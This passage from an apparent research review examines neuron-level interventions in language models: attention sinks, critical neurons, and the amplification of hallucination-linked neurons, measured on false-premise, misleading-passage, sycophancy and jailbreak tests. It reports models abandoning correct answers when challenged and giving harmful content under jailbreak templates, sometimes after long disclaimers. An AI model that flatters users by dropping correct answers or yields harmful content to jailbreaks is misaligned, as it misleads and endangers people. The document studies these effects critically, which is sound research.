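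In between, normalisation rescales the first token's vector. Because the huge channels outweigh all the others, the rescaled vector is almost identical for every prompt. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this vector, which researchers call an attention sink. It seems to serve as a default place for attention that a head does not need elsewhere. Without it, the heads would presumably spread that attention over other words and add irrelevant information to the stream at every later position.

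Very few neurons produce the huge values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron out of the 8,192 in its layer produces nearly all of them, and that one channel of the layer's input switches it on. When the researchers pushed that channel far enough in the opposite direction, the share of attention going to the first token in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. They did not measure perplexity. In the five other models they examined, two or three neurons produce the huge values, and these neurons duplicate one another, since their output vectors have almost the same shape.

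The locations of LLaVA's critical neurons fit this account of the collapses. They are in the second and second-to-last layers, where Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a language model of the same depth, creates and cancels its massive activations. The results of the subset test also fit. If several channels hold huge values, removing one leaves the others large enough to dominate after normalisation, so the first token becomes an ordinary token only when all the huge values are gone.

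The evidence is circumstantial, because neither collapse study measured massive activations before and after removing the critical neurons. Qin and colleagues found the same collapse in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and conclude that the critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale. Their result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but not the loss of massive activations, which a model can depend on at any precision.

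Language models don't seem to need massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. One variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and had a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard design. The dependence on a few extreme channels may therefore result from training with the standard design. No one has tested whether the altered models also lack a small set of critical neurons.

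### Removal compared with other changes

Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' activations by several scaling factors in two 70-billion-parameter models, and measured perplexity each time.

| Scaling factor $\alpha$ | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
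| 0.8 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Setting the activations to zero did the most harm. Halving them hardly mattered, but reducing them to 30% of their original values did severe damage. Reversing their sign did far less damage than zeroing them, even though it changes them more. This would make sense if the model depends mainly on the values in those channels having a very large magnitude, and less on exactly what they are.

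The simple threshold model, in which amplification can always do more damage than removal, fails for these neurons within the tested range, probably because they maintain a condition that the later layers rely on. Amplifying them by a factor of 5 did fairly little damage to DeepSeek's version but raised Llama's perplexity more than two hundredfold. A model's tolerance for losing a group of neurons is thus a poor guide to its tolerance for amplifying them.

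### Redundancy by function

Models that collapse when a few critical neurons are removed can tolerate losing many others. Qin and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons from Llama-3.2-3B, and perplexity rose only from 13.5 to 14.8, whereas removing four critical neurons raised it to 386,563. LLaVA shows the same contrast. Lu and colleagues had to remove 17% to 30% of the neurons in its vision encoder before the descriptions stopped matching the images, and even then the model's perplexity stayed low.

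A model's spare capacity therefore isn't available to every function. A larger model may have many more neurons that carry information about a fact or a topic, but only a handful that keep its attention stable. Behaviours such as over-compliance may be more robust, though neither collapse study measured them. A model that collapses without three critical neurons could still change very little when an experimenter amplifies its H-neurons.

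## Amplifying hallucination-associated neurons in small and large models

The evidence that larger models resist amplification comes mainly from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues scaled H-neurons in six models. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Mistral (7 and 24 billion), and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They selected H-neurons separately in each model, multiplied the neurons' activations by a scaling factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3, and counted how often the model went along with prompts it should have resisted.

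### Selecting the neurons

The researchers began with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness in its word choice. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, leaving out those where it responded that it did not know. This filter removes lucky guesses, but it does not guarantee that the model has learned a particular false answer, because a question also passes if the model gives a different wrong answer each time.

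Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answer tokens in each response, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris". The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution share (CETT) over the answer tokens, and separately over the remaining tokens. The 2,000 responses therefore produced 4,000 training examples, each containing one average share for every neuron.

The classifier had to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses ($y = 1$) from everything else ($y = 0$), which included the answer tokens of right responses and the non-answer tokens of both kinds. The paper's formula for the labels gives 1 to right answers instead. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text treats wrong answers as the class to detect and the later results fit the text. The classifier finds weights $\theta$ that minimise

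$$-\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\theta \cdot x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta \cdot x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of shares in example $i$, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons, because a larger share from them makes the classifier more likely to predict a wrong answer.

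The choice of labels may have influenced what kind of neuron the classifier found. Of the 3,000 negative examples, 2,000 are averages over non-answer tokens. A neuron that is active whenever the model states an answer, right or wrong, helps the classifier reject those 2,000 examples, so it can receive a positive weight. Some H-neurons may therefore respond to answering in general, and amplifying them could make a model more likely to answer without making it less accurate.

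However, the H-neurons can't all be neurons that only detect answering. Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on answer tokens alone, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so such neurons would not have helped. Accuracy on TriviaQA was between 70% and 84%, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers were also more accurate in 17 of the 18 comparisons on other sets of questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they reached 43.1% and the random-neuron classifiers reached 50.6%.

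The researchers set the penalty for each model by trying several values and choosing the one that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA accuracy favours groups of neurons that a model can lose without getting worse at trivia. If a model still performs well without them, that is partly because of how the researchers chose them.

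### Four tests of over-compliance

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise | GPT-4o |
| FaithEval | A question and a passage with made-up information | Choosing the passage's answer | A program that reads the chosen option |
| Sycophancy | A question, then an objection to the model's answer | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one | A program, with GPT-4o as a fallback |
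| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a template designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information | GPT-4o |

In the sycophancy test, the objection was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the questions came from five existing tests of knowledge and mathematics. The jailbreak test used 390 harmful requests, 30 for each of 13 subjects.

Three of the tests can elicit false statements, but only after the prompt has supplied a falsehood or challenged a right answer. None of them measures how often a model is wrong when someone asks an ordinary question. Compliance is also not always a fault. FaithEval scores the passage's answer as correct because it measures whether a model stays faithful to a text, which is what someone wants when they ask for a summary of a novel.

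Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four tests. Gao and colleagues report an average slope of about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. They give no unit, but it is probably percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, since they measure compliance in percent and $\alpha$ is a plain multiplier. If so, raising $\alpha$ from 0 (complete suppression) to 3 (tripling) increased compliance by about 9.1 points in the smaller models and 7.2 points in the larger ones, an increase about a fifth smaller.

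Some of the curves are also irregular, which an average slope doesn't show. On FalseQA and the jailbreak test, compliance in some models fluctuated or dropped at intermediate values of $\alpha$. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then declined as amplification increased. This reversal lowers the average slope for the smaller models, so it can't explain the lower average reported for the larger ones.

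The researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal features outside their normal range. The sycophancy result may also have a more mundane explanation, since a model can abandon a right answer only if it first gives one. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right and abandon 30 of those answers when challenged. Under stronger amplification, it might get only 30 right and abandon 21. The share of right answers it abandons would rise from 50% to 70%, but its sycophancy as a share of all questions would fall from 30% to 21%. It is unclear from the published definition which rate the researchers used.

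### How many neurons each model had scaled

The two slopes are not easy to compare because the perturbation was not the same for every model. The paper reports the H-neurons as a share of all feed-forward neurons, and multiplying that share by the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer gives a count. The table gives ranges because the shares are rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | H-neurons per thousand | Approximate count | Range |
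|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 | 34–36 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 458,752 | 0.35 | 161 | 159–162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 | 7–11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 | 7–19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 | 234–246 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 | 12–34 |

The table's counts are upper estimates of how many neurons Gao and colleagues scaled. They scaled only neurons with positive weights, but the published shares may also include neurons with negative weights. The paper defines H-neurons in one place as those with non-zero weights and in another as those with positive weights.

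The larger models changed less, but the researchers also scaled less than half as large a share of their neurons, an average of 0.07 per thousand compared with 0.16 per thousand in the smaller models. The absolute number of scaled neurons was higher in the larger models, with an average of 92 compared with 68 in the smaller ones.

Which group looks more robust then depends on how the dose is measured. Dividing each average slope by the average share gives 1.9 points of compliance for every 0.1 neurons per thousand in the smaller models and 3.6 points in the larger ones, which would make the larger models nearly twice as sensitive. Dividing by the average number of neurons gives 0.44 points per ten neurons in the smaller models and 0.26 in the larger ones, which would make the larger models about 40% less sensitive. Neither calculation is very reliable, because one model dominates each group's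 average (Mistral-7B among the smaller and Gemma-3-27B among the larger) and neurons differ in strength. But they show that the reported slopes alone aren't enough to determine whether size makes a model more robust.

Comparing models within a family would be fairer. In the Mistral pair, the larger model had about a twelfth as many neurons scaled as the smaller one, which could explain a smaller change in behaviour. In the Llama pair, the larger model had more neurons scaled but a smaller share. The Gemma pair is the only one in which the larger model had both more neurons and a larger share scaled. A flatter curve in Gemma-3-27B than in Gemma-3-4B would therefore be the best evidence in this experiment for an effect of size, but the averages over three models don't show whether the curve was flatter.

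The number of H-neurons found in a model also depends on the classifier's penalty and the strictness of the labels. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, an unreviewed replication project, followed the same method and found 38 H-neurons in Gemma-3-4B, close to the 35 implied by the original paper, with a detection accuracy of 76.5% (compared with 76.9% originally). *Week 2*, an earlier progress report from the same project, reports that when the penalty was weakened by a factor of three, the classifier kept 219 neurons instead of 38 and its accuracy rose to 80.5%. With stricter labels, Cavus and colleagues found only nine neurons using the same model and collection of questions. Tripling the activations of 219 neurons instead of nine will probably produce a very different slope, even though the model's size and redundancy are the same.

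### Whether influence grows in proportion to α

Gao and colleagues justify their range of scaling factors with a short derivation. If an experimenter multiplies neuron $j$'s activation by $\alpha$, its contribution share becomes

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h + (\alpha-1)h_j \rVert},$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's output and $h$ the output of its whole feed-forward layer. In a layer with thousands of neurons, $h_j$ is tiny compared with $h$, so the denominator hardly changes and the share is roughly $\alpha$ times its original value. The researchers conclude that $\alpha$ has a linear relationship with the neuron's functional importance.

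The approximation is good for one weak neuron. If its original share is 0.01 and its output points the same way as the layer's, tripling it gives a share of 0.0294 instead of 0.03. But the experiment scales all the H-neurons at once, and a group can have a much larger share than any of its members. Let $s$ be the length of the group's summed output divided by the length of the layer's output, and $\kappa$ the cosine of the angle between the two. The group's share under scaling is

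$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt{1 + 2(\alpha-1)s\kappa + (\alpha-1)^2 s^2}}.$$

For a group with an original share of 0.3, the result depends heavily on direction:

| Case | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth, as in the approximation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Group points the same way as the layer's output ($\kappa = 1$) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Group is perpendicular to it ($\kappa = 0$) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
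| Group points the opposite way ($\kappa = -1$) | 0.30 | 0.86 | 2.25 |

When the group's output is aligned with the layer's output, amplifying the group also lengthens the layer's output, so the group's share grows more slowly than $\alpha$. When the group's output opposes the layer's, amplifying the group shortens the layer's output, so the group's share grows faster than $\alpha$.

A share of 0.3 is probably much larger than most of these groups had. If a layer's 14,336 neurons had outputs of equal length in unrelated directions, each one's share would be about 0.008. Mistral-7B had the most H-neurons per layer, about five on average. Five typical neurons pointing the same way as the layer would have a joint share of about 0.04, and the approximation would overestimate their share at $\alpha = 3$ by only about 8%. But the H-neurons may be stronger than typical ones. The penalty favors neurons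 whose shares vary a lot, unless the experimenter first puts all the shares on a common scale, and strong neurons tend to vary more. Publishing the group's share in each layer would settle this, and would measure dose much better than the number of neurons does.

Even proportional shares would not establish the stronger claim about functional importance, because the share ignores direction. The derivation also holds the layer's input fixed, but scaling neurons in earlier layers changes the input to later H-neurons, so their activations may already have changed before the experimenter scales them.

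The behaviour looked fairly linear in one case, the replication on Gemma-3-4B. Compliance on FaithEval was 64.2% at $\alpha = 0$, about 66.0% at $\alpha = 1$ (the unmodified model) and 70.5% at $\alpha = 3$. It rose by about 1.8 points per unit of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and by about 2.3 points per unit between 1 and 3.

Individual questions behave quite differently. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* reports that 600 of the 1,000 questions produced a compliant answer at every value of $\alpha$, 262 never did, and only 138 changed. Most of the 138 went from resistance to compliance, but 32 went the other way. According to *Anchor 1 appendix*, a more detailed analysis from the same project, an answer typically stayed resistant up to some value of $\alpha$ and then became compliant. This matches the threshold model, in which the average is nearly straight because the thresholds are spread across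 the range.

The slope therefore measures how many prompts have thresholds between 0 and 3, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to redundancy. For example, a model that already follows the misleading passage 90% of the time can rise by at most 10 percentage points, while one that starts at 60% can rise by up to 40. Any comparison of slopes needs to include the starting rates.

### Random neurons and uncertainty

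Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection, but they do not describe an experiment in which they scaled random neurons. Without that control, the rise in compliance could be a general effect of disturbing the model. A smaller model might then have a steeper slope because any disturbance disrupts it more, regardless of what its H-neurons do.

For Gemma-3-4B, the replicators largely ruled out a general reaction to scaling any group of neurons. On FaithEval, with a prompt that told the model to trust its own knowledge over the passage, scaling the 38 H-neurons raised compliance by 2.09 points per unit of $\alpha$ (95% interval 1.38 to 2.83). Eight random groups of 38 neurons had an average slope of 0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.16. On FalseQA the slope was 1.62 (0.52 to 2.74), and three random groups again had slopes near zero. These slopes are in percentage points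 and are about the same size as those in the original paper, which supports reading its figures as percentage points too.

The control is still not ideal because random neurons probably have smaller outputs than the ones the classifier picks, so tripling them adds less to the residual stream. A stricter control would use neurons that contribute just as much but do not predict wrong answers. The comparison by size would also need a control in every model, but this replication covers only the smallest.

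The original paper reports no interval for either slope, but the uncertainty can be estimated roughly from the replication, whose intervals imply standard errors of about 0.4 points for the FaithEval slope and 0.6 for FalseQA. If all 24 slopes in the original experiment (six models on four tests) had a standard error of 0.6 and their errors were independent, the difference between the two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.25. The observed difference is 0.63, so chance in the selection of prompts probably doesn't explain all of it.

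Variation between models is the bigger problem. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every smaller model had a steeper slope than every larger one, that result would occur by chance once in 20 times. If the slopes overlap, the evidence is weaker still. The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Gao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the finished models still worked on the base versions, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86. They also found that this later training changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. The H-neurons may therefore exist before the later training, but a model mostly learns to refuse harmful requests during it, and developers may well do that training more thoroughly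 for their larger models.

### Scoring that can hide compliance

The scoring method can also flatten a slope or create one. Gao and colleagues cut off answers to harmful requests after 256 tokens. *Week 2* tested the effect of this limit in Gemma-3-4B with a different set of 500 harmful prompts. At $\alpha = 0$, every answer was longer than 256 tokens, and half were longer than 1,238. Many began with a long ethical disclaimer, and the harmful content came only after the limit. At higher $\alpha$, the disclaimers got shorter, so more of the harmful content fell within the limit.

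With the 256-token limit, the rate of harmful answers rose by 6.2 points between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 3$. When the replicators let the model finish its answers, the rate rose from 30.4% to 33.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference (−1.2 to 7.2 points) included zero. Their later results depend on how the judge defines harm. The slope was 2.30 points per unit of $\alpha$ under one scoring guide, with an interval above zero, and 0.46 under another, with an interval that included zero. At least in this model, amplification seems to have changed how the model framed harmful answers more clearly than how often it gave them. If larger models write longer disclaimers, the token limit would also make them look more robust than they are.

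FaithEval has the opposite problem, because a program looks for the letter of the chosen option. In a version of the test that asked for "the exact answer only", Gemma-3-4B increasingly wrote out the answer in words as $\alpha$ rose. The program could not parse 9 of 1,000 answers at first, and 150 at $\alpha = 3$. It put compliance at 63.6%, which looked like a decline, but the figure was 72.1% after the replicators matched the written answers to the options. A reversal in a compliance curve may therefore result from a change in answer format, and a model whose format breaks easily can look robust.

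Incoherent answers can be mistaken for caution on the jailbreak test, but on FalseQA they could raise the compliance rate, because a judge who only looks for a correction of the false premise would count a string of unrelated words as compliance. Gao and colleagues report no separate measure of fluency or general ability at each $\alpha$, and *Week 2* acknowledges the same gap. The replication provides some reassurance for FaithEval, since the replicators recovered a definite answer from 140 of the 150 unreadable responses at $\alpha = 3$. Up to that strength, most of the failures on this test were fluent.

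### How redundancy could produce the difference

In the experiment, amplifying H-neurons generally made these models more compliant, and the three larger models changed somewhat less on average. Redundancy could be the reason for the smaller change, but perhaps not in the sense of spare components taking over.

Suppose two models have the same support for resisting a false premise ($S = 10$) and the same total push towards accepting it ($c = 4$). The small model spreads this push evenly over 100 neurons and the large one over 1,000. A sparse classifier finds 50 of these neurons in each model. In the small model, those 50 supply half the push, and amplifying them flips the answer at $\alpha = 4$. In the large model, they supply a twentieth of it, and the answer flips only at $\alpha = 31$. If $\alpha$ went no higher than 3, neither model would flip on this prompt. But across many prompts with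 different margins, the small model would comply more often as $\alpha$ rose, while the large one would barely change. Amplifying all the responsible neurons would flip the answer in both models at $\alpha = 2.5$.

In this example, the large model is robust to scaling the neurons on the classifier's short list, but no more robust than the small model to scaling a complete list. One could test for this by gradually weakening the classifier's penalty so that it selects more neurons, and scaling each longer list. If the larger model's slope rises to match the smaller model's, the short list missed most of a widely spread signal. If it stays lower even after adding neurons stops improving detection, wider margins or better training are more likely explanations. The list of 219 neurons in Gemma-3-4B would be a natural starting point, but the replicators scaled only the 38 on the shorter list.

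Comparing models by size would also require the amplification to have an equal direct effect in each model. Gupta and colleagues matched the direct support they removed from each Pythia model before comparing the harm. An experimenter could do the same here by choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each model, so that the amplified neurons directly shifted the margin between accepting and rejecting a premise by the same amount. Any remaining difference would then come from the starting margins and from how later layers respond, which the experimenter could measure separately.

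## Repeat tests that measure factual errors

Gao and colleagues found that H-neurons affect over-compliance, but none of their four tests measured how often a model gets an ordinary question wrong. Five later studies tried to change the rate of factual errors by altering neurons or similar components that predict those errors. Their results range from no measurable effect to an almost complete loss of accuracy.

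### Two null results

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi chose H-neurons separately for each of six domains in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each set contained fewer than 0.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. They multiplied these neurons' activations by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3, and the models answered 200 new questions per domain at each setting.

Removing the neurons raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 0.19 percentage points, or about seven more errors in 3,600 answers. Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect. The p-value for removal (0.316) implies a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the true average effect is unlikely to be much more than half a point.

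Effects that cancel out can still produce an average near zero. Vaddi and Vaddi define H-neurons as those with non-zero weights in the classifier, which would include neurons whose activity predicts right answers. If they scaled these together with neurons that predict wrong answers, any benefit from one group could offset harm from the other. Five of the six domains also have a fixed set of possible answers, so a model with weakened H-neurons cannot say that it doesn't know.

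Vankadaru and colleagues steered the four models in which they had detected medical hallucinations. In the layer where detection worked best, they changed the activations of neurons selected by contribution share. They also steered along two directions from that layer: the one along which the activations vary most, and the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. They used random neurons and unrelated directions as controls.

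Steering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. These figures are probably changes in the probability of a correct answer, which would make them 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points. The difference between them was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make the models reliably more or less correct. The researchers also ran a separate comparison for each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

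Some of those comparisons were unlikely to detect an effect. The researchers tested the intervention on only a fifth of the data, and the models rarely hallucinated on the automatically generated research questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave 89 hallucinated answers in the full dataset, so the test portion would contain about 18. The null result is more convincing on the medical board exam, where the test portion contains roughly 600 to 1,500 hallucinated answers per model.

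In two of the four models, however, the probes mostly detected which dataset a question came from. The neurons selected in those models may respond to the type of question. If so, there was little reason to expect that steering them would correct an answer.

### Accuracy that falls in both directions

Cavus and colleagues scaled far fewer neurons and did find significant effects. They scaled nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and tested it on TriviaQA. They also scaled seven in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They used 500 questions per condition and repeated each test with five random seeds.

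| Model and test | Neurons removed ($\alpha = 0$) | Unmodified ($\alpha = 1$) | Neurons doubled ($\alpha = 2$) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Removing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ, though it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused errors. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, as expected, by 0.6 and 1.9 points respectively. Cavus and colleagues interpret the removal results as confirming that H-neurons have causal control. The results show at most that the neurons influence answers, and do not support the claim that they cause hallucinations.

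The comparison with random neurons is also weaker evidence than it seems. Changing random neurons in the same layers, presumably by removing them, lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of removing H-neurons. On BioASQ, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than removing H-neurons caused.

The significance tests probably overstate the evidence as well. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five more wrong answers out of 500. An exact test could not give the reported p-value of 0.026 from so few changes, even if every changed answer went from right to wrong. So the researchers probably pooled the five runs. If the runs used the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent.

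The unexpected sign has several possible explanations. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so some of the nine may predict right answers. Their scoring counts any explicit refusal to answer as wrong, so if removing H-neurons makes a model more willing to admit ignorance, its measured accuracy could fall even as it makes fewer false statements. The neurons may also do something useful, so that any change to them slightly lowers accuracy. The researchers did not test general ability after the intervention, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

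### Fake citations in a 32-billion-parameter model

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, produced much larger changes. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic papers from memory and checked each part of every reference against a database and the web. For each of five fields (title, authors, year, venue and the permanent identifier called a DOI), they searched for neurons whose contribution shares predicted an error in that field.

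Their selection method was more careful than training a single sparse probe. They trained the classifier on 20 random halves of the data, kept neurons that it chose in more than 60% of those runs, and then discarded any with negative weights. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each field, out of about 1.77 million in the model. When they repeated the search with shuffled labels, no neurons passed.

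The table shows accuracy on each field when the researchers scaled that field's own neurons.

| Field | Neurons | Removed ($\alpha = 0$) | Unmodified ($\alpha = 1$) | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 82.8% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 23.7% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
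| Venue | 51 | 35.1% | 41.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 55.2% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Quadrupling the activations lowered accuracy on every field, and almost no titles remained correct. Doubling them lowered title accuracy by only 3.1 points, so nearly all of the drop in title accuracy occurred between $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 4$. A researcher who stopped at $\alpha = 2$ would have concluded that the title neurons have little influence.

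The benefit from removing the neurons is much less certain. Title and author accuracy rose by more than 6 points, but DOI accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on years and venues fell. Each condition covered only about 100 references, from ten topics and two citation styles. At that sample size, the standard error of a difference in title accuracy is nearly 6 points, and probably more because references on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together.

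Title accuracy was 22.9 points higher after removing the chosen neurons than after removing random ones, but this comparison makes the benefit look larger because removing random neurons lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. Such a large drop is surprising when so few of the 1.77 million neurons were removed. A small disturbance may lead the model to list different papers, some of which it knows less well, and with 100 references that could shift the score considerably. Even with this control, the difference across fields was not significant (p = 0.062).

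Chen, Quan and colleagues had no random control for amplification, so they can't rule out that quadrupling any group of equally active neurons would do similar damage. Amplifying the title neurons also sharply lowered accuracy on the other fields, with author accuracy falling to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. But amplifying the DOI neurons lowered only DOI accuracy and raised accuracy on the other four fields by 4 to 11 points, which a general disturbance would not explain.

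Under amplification, 99% of the outputs kept the correct structure, so the model could still follow a format. But the researchers did not measure fluency beyond that check. An invented but plausible title and a string of unrelated words can both fit the structure, and only the title would be a hallucination in the usual sense.

This experiment shows that a fairly large model can fail badly when a researcher amplifies about 0.01% of its neurons. It doesn't show whether a smaller model would fail sooner, because the researchers scaled neurons in only one model.

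### Detection and suppression across three models

In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes: OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and LLaMA 3-8B. In each model, they trained a probe on the residual stream and chose the 50 dimensions that most strongly indicated a hallucination. These dimensions are coordinates of the stream, not feed-forward neurons.

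The researchers then reduced those dimensions only where they exceeded a typical level for correct answers. In the offline version, they altered a stored activation and reran the probe on it. In the live version, they altered the stream during generation only when the probe gave a hallucination probability above 45%, and they made stronger changes at higher probabilities.

They conclude that hallucination becomes easier to detect but harder to suppress as models grow. Detection did improve with size, but the trend in suppression depends on how one measures it:

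| Model | Detection (AUROC) | Share of stream changed | Drop in hallucination score, offline | Selectivity, offline | Drop in hallucination score, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.754 | 6.5% | 4.5% | 3.5 | −1.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.888 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.898 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 5.6 | 6.8% |

Selectivity is the drop in the probe's score on hallucinated answers divided by the drop on correct ones. It was lowest in the middle model and highest in the largest. The offline drop shrank as model size increased, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but the live drop grew.

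Even the offline trend may come from the experiment's design. The researchers changed 50 dimensions of the stream in every model, which is a much smaller share of the 4,096 in LLaMA 3-8B than of the 768 in OPT-125M. The three models also come from different families, with different training data and architectures, which makes it impossible to attribute a difference between them to size.

A lower probe score doesn't show that a model makes fewer errors. The probe gives these 50 dimensions its largest positive weights, so reducing them offline lowers its score whether or not the model uses them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the more relevant test. With live suppression, LLaMA 3-8B chose the right option on 33 of 100 questions instead of 29, while each of the smaller models got one fewer right. Yocam and colleagues disregard the smaller models' results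 because those models started close to random guessing, but Phi-3-mini started at 29, the same score as LLaMA 3-8B. LLaMA's gain of four right answers could easily be due to chance.

### The results side by side

| Study | Models | Components changed | Strength | Control | Effect on factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3B to 8B | Under 0.1% of neurons | $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 | Random neurons: almost no change | No significant change; all shifts under 1 point |
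| Vankadaru and colleagues | Four, 7B to 8B | Selected neurons or a direction in one layer | Steering at rising strength | Random neurons: nearly as much change | No significant change in 16 comparisons |
| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4B | 7 or 9 neurons | $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 | Random neurons: −1.4 and +1.8 points | Removal: −2.4 and −0.9 points; doubling: −0.6 and −1.9 |
| Chen, Quan and colleagues | One, 32B | 30 to 224 neurons per field | $\alpha$ from 0 to 4 | Random removal: −2 to −16 points | Removal: −6 to +7 points; quadrupling: −9 to −72 |
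| Yocam and colleagues | Three, 125M to 8B | 50 residual-stream dimensions | Suppression only | Other suppression methods | +4 right answers in 100 in the largest model, −1 in the others |

### Why the results disagree

The repeat tests measured factual errors, whereas the original experiment measured over-compliance, and this probably explains much of the difference in their results. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behaviour being tested.

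Gao and colleagues found H-neurons using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. The model often won't know the answers to such questions, and weakening its tendency to answer anyway can't supply the missing facts. At best, it declines to answer, which an accuracy score counts as a failure, and in a multiple-choice test it must still pick an option. In the threshold model, H-neurons could strongly affect the margin between answering and declining but barely affect the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would reveal such an effect.

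Results from models that describe images fit this explanation. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that weakening certain components reduced hallucinated objects by 40% to 76%, at a cost of no more than 2 points of accuracy. The correct information is available in the image, so weakening a false signal can let it prevail. (If a model claimed fewer absent objects without becoming more accurate on the same questions, though, it must also have missed more objects that were present.)

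Even two tests of truthfulness can give opposite impressions. Nguyen, who replicated the over-compliance experiment on Gemma-3-4B, also steered that model towards truthful answers. The steered model did better on multiple-choice questions but often declined to answer open-ended ones.

Another possibility is that the neurons are active when the model makes errors but don't cause them. For instance, a neuron might respond to unfamiliar names, which would make it active before most wrong answers even if it contributed to none of them.

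In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers trained a probe to detect when a model was reasoning from a corrupted earlier value. When they replaced the corrupted value, the probe's detection rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Much of the error evidently did not depend on what the probe detected.

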